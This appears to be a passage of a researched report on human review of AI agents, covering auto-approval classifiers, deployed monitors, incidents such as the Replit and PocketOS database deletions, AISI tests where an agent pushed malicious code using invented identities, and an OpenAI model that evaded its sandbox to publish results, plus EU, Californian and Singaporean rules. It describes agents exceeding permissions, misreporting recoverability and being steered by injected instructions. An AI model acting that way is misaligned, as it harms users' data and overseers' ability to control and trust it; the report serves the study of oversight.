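
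The second comparison is a weaker test of the reviewers than it seems, because only 0.09% of the attacks worked on the Claude models without auto mode, which left the classifier almost nothing to prevent. Auto-review had more attacks to prevent, and it reduced the success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic paid for the test, and it notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

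Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so they may have done different work in each. And because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, auto mode's would be lower if the system flagged more harmless sessions there, even if auto mode prevented no harm.

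An independent stress test produced a much less favourable result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account, reports that auto mode failed to stop 115 of 142 actions (81%) that went beyond what the user had authorised. The testers built their 128 scenarios around this weakness, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use. Some misses occurred because the classifier never checks edits inside a project, but even among the kinds of action it does check, the miss rate was about 70%. A team that often gives its agents vague instructions should probably expect a higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%.

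OpenAI has disclosed some limits of its Auto-review system. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which someone could mislead it into approving a command. They also warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't monitor.

### More code than people can review

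Agents are more productive with fewer approval prompts, but people still have to review their work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Teams that use auto mode also submit about 25% more code changes, although early adopters may have been busier anyway. At several of these companies, engineers review the finished change instead of approving each command, so the human checkpoint comes later and involves far more reading.

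Meta's experience suggests that agent-written code can overwhelm human reviewers. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that lines of code per developer rose by 105.9% in a year, with agents responsible for more than 80% of the growth, while the share of changes that got a timely review fell. In response, Meta built RADAR, which estimates the risk of each change and reviews the safer ones automatically. It has examined more than 535,000 changes and accepted over 331,000 without waiting for a person.

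The changes RADAR accepted caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of those that people reviewed. This suggests that RADAR is good at recognising which changes are safe, which a team needs to know before it takes people out of part of the process. RADAR leaves the risky changes to people, so the difference in rates doesn't mean that it reviews fifty times better than they do.

### Approval or containment

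Agent developers disagree about how much a person should approve. Some want a person to approve every consequential action. Others would rather limit what the agent can access, have software screen what it does within those limits, and let people interrupt it.

Supporters of human approval can point out that most of the classifier's mistakes concern whether the user agreed to something, which the user can settle with one word. The evidence of fatigue comes from people who face dozens of prompts a session, nearly all about routine commands. If a harness asked only about irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of calls, a person would see eight prompts per 1,000 calls, few enough to read properly. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. When it introduced auto mode, it conceded that anyone who had been approving every action carefully would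 arguably be worse off with it.

The argument for containment is that a firm boundary works even when no one is paying attention. In a security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending out secret login details. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, asking her for approval or checking the action against her wishes would have helped little. A block on outgoing connections would have stopped it, and login details kept outside the sandbox can't leak from it. Containment also suits people who can't judge what they are approving. Anthropic put Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files) partly because its users can't be expected to understand commands.

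But a boundary needs openings for the agent to do anything useful. Claude Cowork needed access to Anthropic's servers, and an outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make it upload the user's documents there, to an attacker's account, even though the boundary worked as designed. For the refund agent, the opening is `pay_refund`. A sandbox can't check whether a payment is correct, and capping refunds at the order price wouldn't have helped with the bigger grinder, which did cost €129.

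Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving every action. This works well for an hour of programming, where the user can notice a problem, stop the agent and restore the earlier files. It protects the shop much less when the agent pays a customer, because the payment takes about a second and the customer may not send it back.

For coding agents, the evidence favours a sandbox and automatic screening over asking for approval of every command. A refund agent takes fewer steps, and it is more obvious which one can't be undone, so requiring approval just before larger payments adds little work and guards against a mistake that containment can't detect.

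## Incidents with and without a human decision

A typical mistake by the refund agent costs €45, but an agent with access to a company's live systems can stop the whole business with one wrong call. The table lists six incidents from 2025 and 2026. The companies involved still dispute some details.

| Incident | What the agent did | Could anyone undo it? | Did a person have to approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
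| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database | Yes, though the agent denied it | Only according to the agent's instructions |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a live database through a hosting company | Yes, from the host's own backups | No |
| Amazon's cloud service, December 2025 | Reportedly deleted and rebuilt a system | Yes, reportedly after 13 hours | Disputed |
| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | Gave an engineer wrong advice | The site came back | An engineer acted on the advice |
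| UK government tests, July 2026 | Submitted malicious code to a public project | The code never took effect | Yes, and the project's maintainer refused |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Published results on a public website | No | No, but a sandbox should have blocked it |

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from the programming platform Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

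The account on SaaStr's website mentions eleven warnings in capital letters. They were text for the model to read, and nothing in Replit's software enforced them. Replit also used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. The agent could therefore delete real records with the same tool it needed for trying things out.

It is hard to know what an approval step would have achieved. During the freeze, Lemkin would presumably have refused any change to the database. A few days earlier, he might have approved the same command because he thought it affected only test data. The approval screen would have helped then only if it showed that the database was live.

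After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he recovered the data. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback also covered database changes. The deletion was reversible, but the agent misinformed the person who had to decide what to do next. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. An employee dealing with a failed run should likewise look up the recovery options herself instead of relying on the agent.

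Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. He also announced separate databases for development and live use, better ways to restore data, and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. These measures restrict the agent's tools or make its mistakes easier to undo, but none adds an approval step. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode can enforce a code freeze.

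The second deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment. When its login details didn't match, the agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

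To make the call, the agent used an access token from a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also permitted deletions. The agent had no dedicated tool for deleting the live database, but it could run commands and read files, including the one containing this token with far too many permissions. To find out what an agent can do, a team therefore has to check every password and token the agent can reach, as well as its tools.

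Nobody approved the deletion. Railway's API didn't ask for confirmation, and Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor's approval prompts were on. Railway's Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the API deleted volumes immediately. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since extended this period to all deletions, including those made through the API.

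A delay works better than an approval prompt for this kind of mistake. An approver who saw only the volume's ID might easily have taken it for part of the test environment. With a delay, nobody has to recognise the mistake in advance. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so he would have had plenty of time to cancel the deletion. A delay protects much less against a mistake that goes unnoticed, such as the €129 refund.

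At first, the loss seemed permanent. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, while people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings. He spent the day helping his customers reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data from its own backups within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The deletion was reversible, but it still disrupted these businesses because it took a weekend to find that out.

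The two companies disagree about who was to blame. Railway's chief executive pointed to a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, and complained that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace or project, but concedes that Railway didn't make this option obvious. Crane also wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent can't give itself, for example by text message. Railway's delay would probably have spared him the disruption that weekend, but it doesn't meet this demand.

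### Amazon's disputed outages

In December 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lost access to Cost Explorer, a service for tracking their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. The interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four unnamed sources, who said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

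Amazon blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. According to The Decoder, the company added that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon also rejects the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Amazon's post doesn't describe what Kiro did, and the newspaper's version doesn't rule out overly broad permissions. An agent can choose a destructive action, and loose permissions can allow it. Amazon also called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved. Testing that claim would require knowing how often engineers with the same permissions cause outages with and without an agent, and Amazon hasn't published that comparison.

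Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder thinks this fits poorly with the explanation of user error. But a second reviewer is a sensible precaution against mistakes by an engineer or an agent, so the new rule doesn't settle the dispute. Neither side has said what the engineer saw before Kiro made the changes.

A second dispute followed in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents over several months. The Financial Times, which saw two versions of the document, found that someone had removed the mention of GenAI before a meeting about the outages.

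According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026) and, in a post, called reports of new approval requirements false. However, a senior vice-president's note, obtained by CNBC, announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. If the extra scrutiny applies to all such changes, whether or not AI helped to write them, the note and the denial could both be accurate. Amazon therefore isn't a safe example of a company that introduced human sign-off for AI-assisted code.

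Amazon accepts that an AI tool played a part in one of the March incidents. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The tool only read information, and a person decided what to do with it, but the site was still affected. A second engineer would have prevented this only by knowing the wiki was out of date or checking the advice against another source. The refund agent could cause the same problem if it read an old returns policy and the approval screen repeated its conclusion. The employee would be better able to judge the refund if the screen showed the policy itself and the date it was last revised.

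### A maintainer who refused

In one case, a person's decision stopped an agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, normally against simulated networks. In the tests described in its *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. An agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the agents' actions in these tests.

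The maintainer had several advantages over someone facing a permission prompt. A proposed change to an open-source project does nothing until a maintainer accepts it, so a maintainer can safely wait or ignore it. The maintainer could also read the code itself, and had no interest in this agent's success, whereas a person approving a request from their own agent usually wants the task finished. AISI didn't test whether any of these advantages mattered, but each could plausibly have helped.

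This checkpoint belonged to the open-source project. Nobody at AISI had to approve what the agents posted or whom they contacted. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July 2026, and staff discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. They stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. It is now restricting internet access, adding live monitoring that can block actions, and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

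Because AISI examined all 122 runs, its report includes a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, which the other cases lack. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Nine of those runs used Mythos 5, about one in five of the 43 runs with that model.

That high rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use. AISI had removed the usual safeguards, and errors in some of the instructions made the task seem impossible without going beyond its limits. The runs also influenced each other, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

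### Approving one action or watching the whole run

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which no outsider could intervene in time. The company had given some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In an internal evaluation, the model took on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, but under the contest's rules, participants submit them on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules, got past the sandbox's restrictions and published its method.

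OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. Publishing should therefore be treated as irreversible, like making a payment or sending a message, because removing a post doesn't undo what people have learned from it. The damage was slight because the model had shared a useful training method. Publishing a customer list would have been far more serious.

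An approval step before publishing might have helped, but only if the reviewer knew about the instruction to use Slack. Otherwise, she would have seen a contest entry posted where contest entries were supposed to go. OpenAI also describes a run in which the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. Each step could look acceptable on its own, although nobody would have approved the outcome.

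OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored it with a monitor that examines the entire run so far. If that history shows signs that the model is ignoring a restriction, the monitor can trigger a human checkpoint by pausing the session and alerting the user, who decides whether to continue.

The refund agent could run into a similar problem. Suppose the shop's manager tells it in the morning not to discuss the weak lids with customers until the manufacturer has replied. The agent searches the staff chat, copies what it finds about the lids into a note on the order and, hours later, uses the note in a reply to a customer. It has permission to read the chat, write notes and answer customers. An employee who approves only the reply sees a polite explanation of why the lid cracked. A monitor that can read the whole trace can connect the reply to the morning's instruction and to the staff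 chat. It can also detect a series of small refunds to the same customer, or repeated attempts at an action the harness has already refused.

The employee could do all this herself if the screen showed her the full trace, but she would have to read it again for every request. Even with a full log, the volunteers tested by Hossain and colleagues missed some violations that took several steps. A monitor can read everything each time and alert her only when something looks wrong.

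Single actions still need approval when the run is monitored. The purpose of a series of steps may become clear only at the last one, and if that step is a payment, pausing afterwards is too late. A monitor that raises too many false alarms would also bring back the problem of tired reviewers. OpenAI made its first version deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

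There is little evidence that the monitor works. OpenAI replayed a small number of situations where the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of its unwanted actions. OpenAI gives no figures and notes that the model may not attempt the same thing in every replay.

OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low in severity. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out, which may explain its low rating. The harm a command could have done matters more than its actual outcome when deciding where to put a checkpoint.

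OpenAI reports no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. But it had also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, so the result can't be attributed to the monitor alone. A short clean record also can't rule out rare failures, as with the shop's flawless supplier payments.

### How much weight a case can bear

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. The Replit deletion showed that an agent can ignore a code freeze even when its instructions are in capital letters. A case also gives the order of events, which helps a team find the same weaknesses in its own systems. After reading about PocketOS, the shop could search the refund agent's machine for stored passwords and check what each one permits.

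Published incidents can't show how often such failures happen. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, but people rarely post about an agent that worked as intended. Quiet mistakes, such as the €129 refund, are also missing. If the number of published incidents doubles in a year, agents may have become more dangerous, or companies may be using twice as many of them.

A case without a checkpoint also cannot prove that a checkpoint would have prevented the damage. That depends on whether the reviewer would have noticed the problem, and both Lemkin and Crane were mistaken about what their agents could access. Successful checkpoints are seldom reported, because when an employee rejects a dangerous command, there is usually nothing to report. The public knows about the maintainer's refusal because AISI investigated its own tests.

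The details of published cases need checking too. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back. Crane wrote his widely shared post before Railway had recovered the database, so it describes months of bookings as gone. Leib's article describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, but the two are separate companies.

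The agents' own explanations are especially weak evidence. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and Cursor's listed the rules it had broken. But a model confronted with a deletion will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the command. Replit's agent was also wrong about whether Lemkin could restore the data. The trace of calls and results from before the deletion is a much better source.

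The shop can fill some of these gaps with its own records. If it logs every refund the agent proposes, along with each rejection and the reason for it, a wrong refund that an employee stops becomes a documented near miss. The shop also knows how many refunds the agent proposed in total.

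## Laws and official guidance on human review

The shop can decide whether an employee must approve an €84 refund. It has less freedom if it uses an agent to choose among job applicants, dismiss a warehouse worker or decide which customers may pay in instalments. Laws in the European Union and California require human involvement in some such decisions, but they differ on when the person must act and how much they must do. Singapore has published voluntary guidance specifically for agents.

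### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. These include stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. The refund agent almost certainly isn't high-risk, but an agent that ranked applicants for a job at the shop would be.

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the current rules on human oversight. The company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the company that uses it (the deployer), or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate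 and proportionate.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example with an agent that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that it often misreads foreign school grades |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that she may accept a ranking too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 80 is a probability or a percentile |
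| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can interview someone the agent ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She can halt it without leaving some applicants with two contradictory emails |

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. Article 14 is mainly about what the overseer can do, and a system could meet it with monitoring and a stop button. But the power to override an irreversible action is of little use after the agent has taken it. Once the agent has emailed a rejection, the shop can apologise and invite the applicant after all, but she may have taken another job. A provider would struggle to argue that people can effectively oversee such an agent unless the emails wait for some time before they go out.

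The automation bias requirement is modest, because a person can know about the bias and still give in to it. A general warning was rarely enough for the people who worked with secretly manipulated agents.

Article 14 contains one checkpoint in the strict sense. It applies to remote biometric identification, which is recognising people from a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A false match can do a great deal of harm in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule in these areas if they consider it disproportionate.

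How much the second person adds depends on how deployers interpret "separately" in Article 14, which doesn't expressly forbid that person from seeing the first one's answer. In the hospital study, nurses' double checks were rarely independent. A deployer that wanted the benefit of two checks would hide the first person's answer from the second.

### What the deployer must do, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. When police use a system to identify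 people from recorded footage, they may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output.

Article 26 doesn't specify how much time an overseer needs. An employee with full authority to overrule the hiring agent has 12 seconds per application if she must review 300 an hour. One could reasonably argue that she lacks the necessary support, but no regulator has yet decided such a case under the Act.

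These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products. The shop would therefore have until December 2027 to make its hiring agent comply with Articles 14 and 26.

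### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has covered some of the same decisions since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. Refusing an €84 refund would rarely be significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

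A company may fully automate such a decision only if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. This review happens after the decision, and only for people who request it. If the shop wrongly refuses a customer instalments and she buys her grinder elsewhere instead of requesting a review, no employee ever looks at the mistake.

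Much therefore depends on the word "solely". Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement has to be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Without these requirements, companies could easily avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each decision with a single click.

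The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A process can therefore still fall under Article 22 when a person makes the final decision.

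Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and it maintained that employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not convinced that the employees' role was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge they had.

If the shop's agent recommended which customers may pay in instalments, and an employee confirmed each refusal without opening the customer's file, the shop would have trouble defending the refusals as human decisions. It would have a better case if the employee saw the customer's income and payment history, sometimes reached a different conclusion and recorded her reasons. A high rate of approving the agent's recommendations wouldn't by itself show whether a human made the decisions.

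In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in the same reform package as the AI Act amendment. The new wording would clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

### California's law on discipline and dismissal

If the shop's American branch is in California, a new law will apply when it disciplines or dismisses employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, often called the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* reproduces the statute, which covers automated systems that assist or replace human judgement by producing a score, classification or recommendation.

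An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. This reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

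The employee must then receive a written notice stating that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The notice must also name a contact for questions. On request, the employer must describe the employee's data that the system used.

The statute is weak on what counts as corroboration. *SB 947* (2026), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, mentions a company whose delivery van cameras wrongly penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. A manager who checks such a penalty against the camera system's own list of incidents will find that the two agree. If she watches the footage or talks to the driver, she may discover that another car caused the incident. The statute allows her to use the data that produced the output, so a careless employer could argue that checking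 the list is enough.

The version of the bill that the committee analysed in June was stricter on this point, because it required the human reviewer to conduct an independent investigation. It also protected independent contractors, whom the enacted definition of an employee doesn't mention. The new law may therefore not help an app driver who works as a contractor and whose account the company closes. Earlier versions let workers sue for damages, according to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 947*. The final text leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

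Employers may also try to avoid the corroboration rule by arguing that they didn't rely "primarily" on the system. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) says that the statute doesn't define the word and that courts will probably test it. But once it is established in an enforcement case that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A branch that kept no record of what its managers looked at would find either hard to prove.

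The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If an hour-long review by a manager costs $40, the expected penalty for a single violation exceeds that cost only if the chance of paying it is above 8%. But a dismissal could involve several violations, and a court can also award damages, including punitive damages, and lawyers' fees. For most employers, damages and fees are probably a stronger reason to comply than the penalty.

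### Singapore's guidance for agents

The European and Californian rules apply to automated systems in general. In January 2026, Singapore's government launched a voluntary framework specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Under the framework, companies should first limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, then define the significant points at which a person must approve its actions.

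*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), came out of an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, among them AI companies, government institutes and universities. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, the tenth of which is human oversight. Several of the others affect how well oversight can work, including least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions it needs), auditability, legibility and the ability to interrupt an agent.

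Under the oversight principle, checkpoints depend on how risky and reversible an action is, and companies may relax approvals as an agent proves reliable. Basing checkpoints on risk and reversibility resembles the cost rule and the tiers that cloud companies recommend. Relaxing approvals needs care, because an agent can appear reliable when its reviewers have missed its mistakes.

For example, reviewing the shop's 50 largest refunds each day pays for itself if more than about 0.25% of them are wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is lower, the shop would need about 1,200 of these refunds in a row without a mistake, which would take 24 days. Its ordinary reviewers catch only 60% of wrong proposals, so someone would have to check the 1,200 refunds much more thoroughly than they do.

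Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is much more mature for some of the ten principles than for others. They also spread responsibility across model developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, because none of these groups can make an agent safe alone. The deleted database at PocketOS is a good example of why responsibility needs to be shared.

### How the texts differ

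The three laws have different triggers and ask different things of the reviewer.

| | What triggers human involvement | What makes it meaningful | Duty to measure how many errors reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk system | Competence, training, authority and support, with the power to override and stop | None stated |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Authority and competence to change the decision, using all the relevant data | None stated |
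| California, SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal that relies primarily on an automated system | Corroboration from the system's data or other evidence | None stated |

All three laws depend mainly on what a system does to people, whereas the Singapore guidance starts from the agent's action. If an agent is about to pay $1 million to the wrong supplier, the shop could lose the money without any of the three laws requiring a checkpoint. The Singapore guidance would call for one because the payment is risky and hard to reverse. California's law applies to a written warning to an employee, even though the employer can withdraw it. A company that follows only the laws may therefore leave its most expensive actions unchecked, while considering only money and reversibility may cause it to overlook a decision that legally needs a person.

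The laws also require a human reviewer. An automatic reviewer like the ones in Claude Code and Codex can screen a hiring agent's proposals, but it can't replace the natural persons in Article 14 or the human who corroborates a dismissal in California. Bengio and colleagues warn that as AI companies use AI to oversee other AI internally, people may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. An employee who sees only a second model's verdict on a dismissal may have the same difficulty.

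None of the three laws expressly requires a company to measure its reviewers' detection rate. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with this requirement. It adds that countries including Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules on human involvement.

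For the hiring agent, an inspector can confirm in an afternoon that a stop button works, that the overseers attended a course and that they are allowed to overrule a ranking. To find out whether the overseers notice a wrong ranking, someone has to test them with planted errors. A government agency that followed Green's proposal would need such a test. Without it, two companies could both pass the inspection even if one company's overseers caught 75% of the errors and the other's caught 15%.

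Enforcement records can't fill this gap yet either. Article 14 and California's law have not begun to apply, so no company has had to defend its reviewers under either. The GDPR rulings help show what courts accept as human involvement, but the judges in the Uber case asked who the reviewers were and what they did, not how many wrongful accusations the reviewers caught.

If the logs that Article 26 requires record both the agent's recommendations and the overseers' final decisions, they could eventually show how often overseers changed a ranking, but not which errors they missed.
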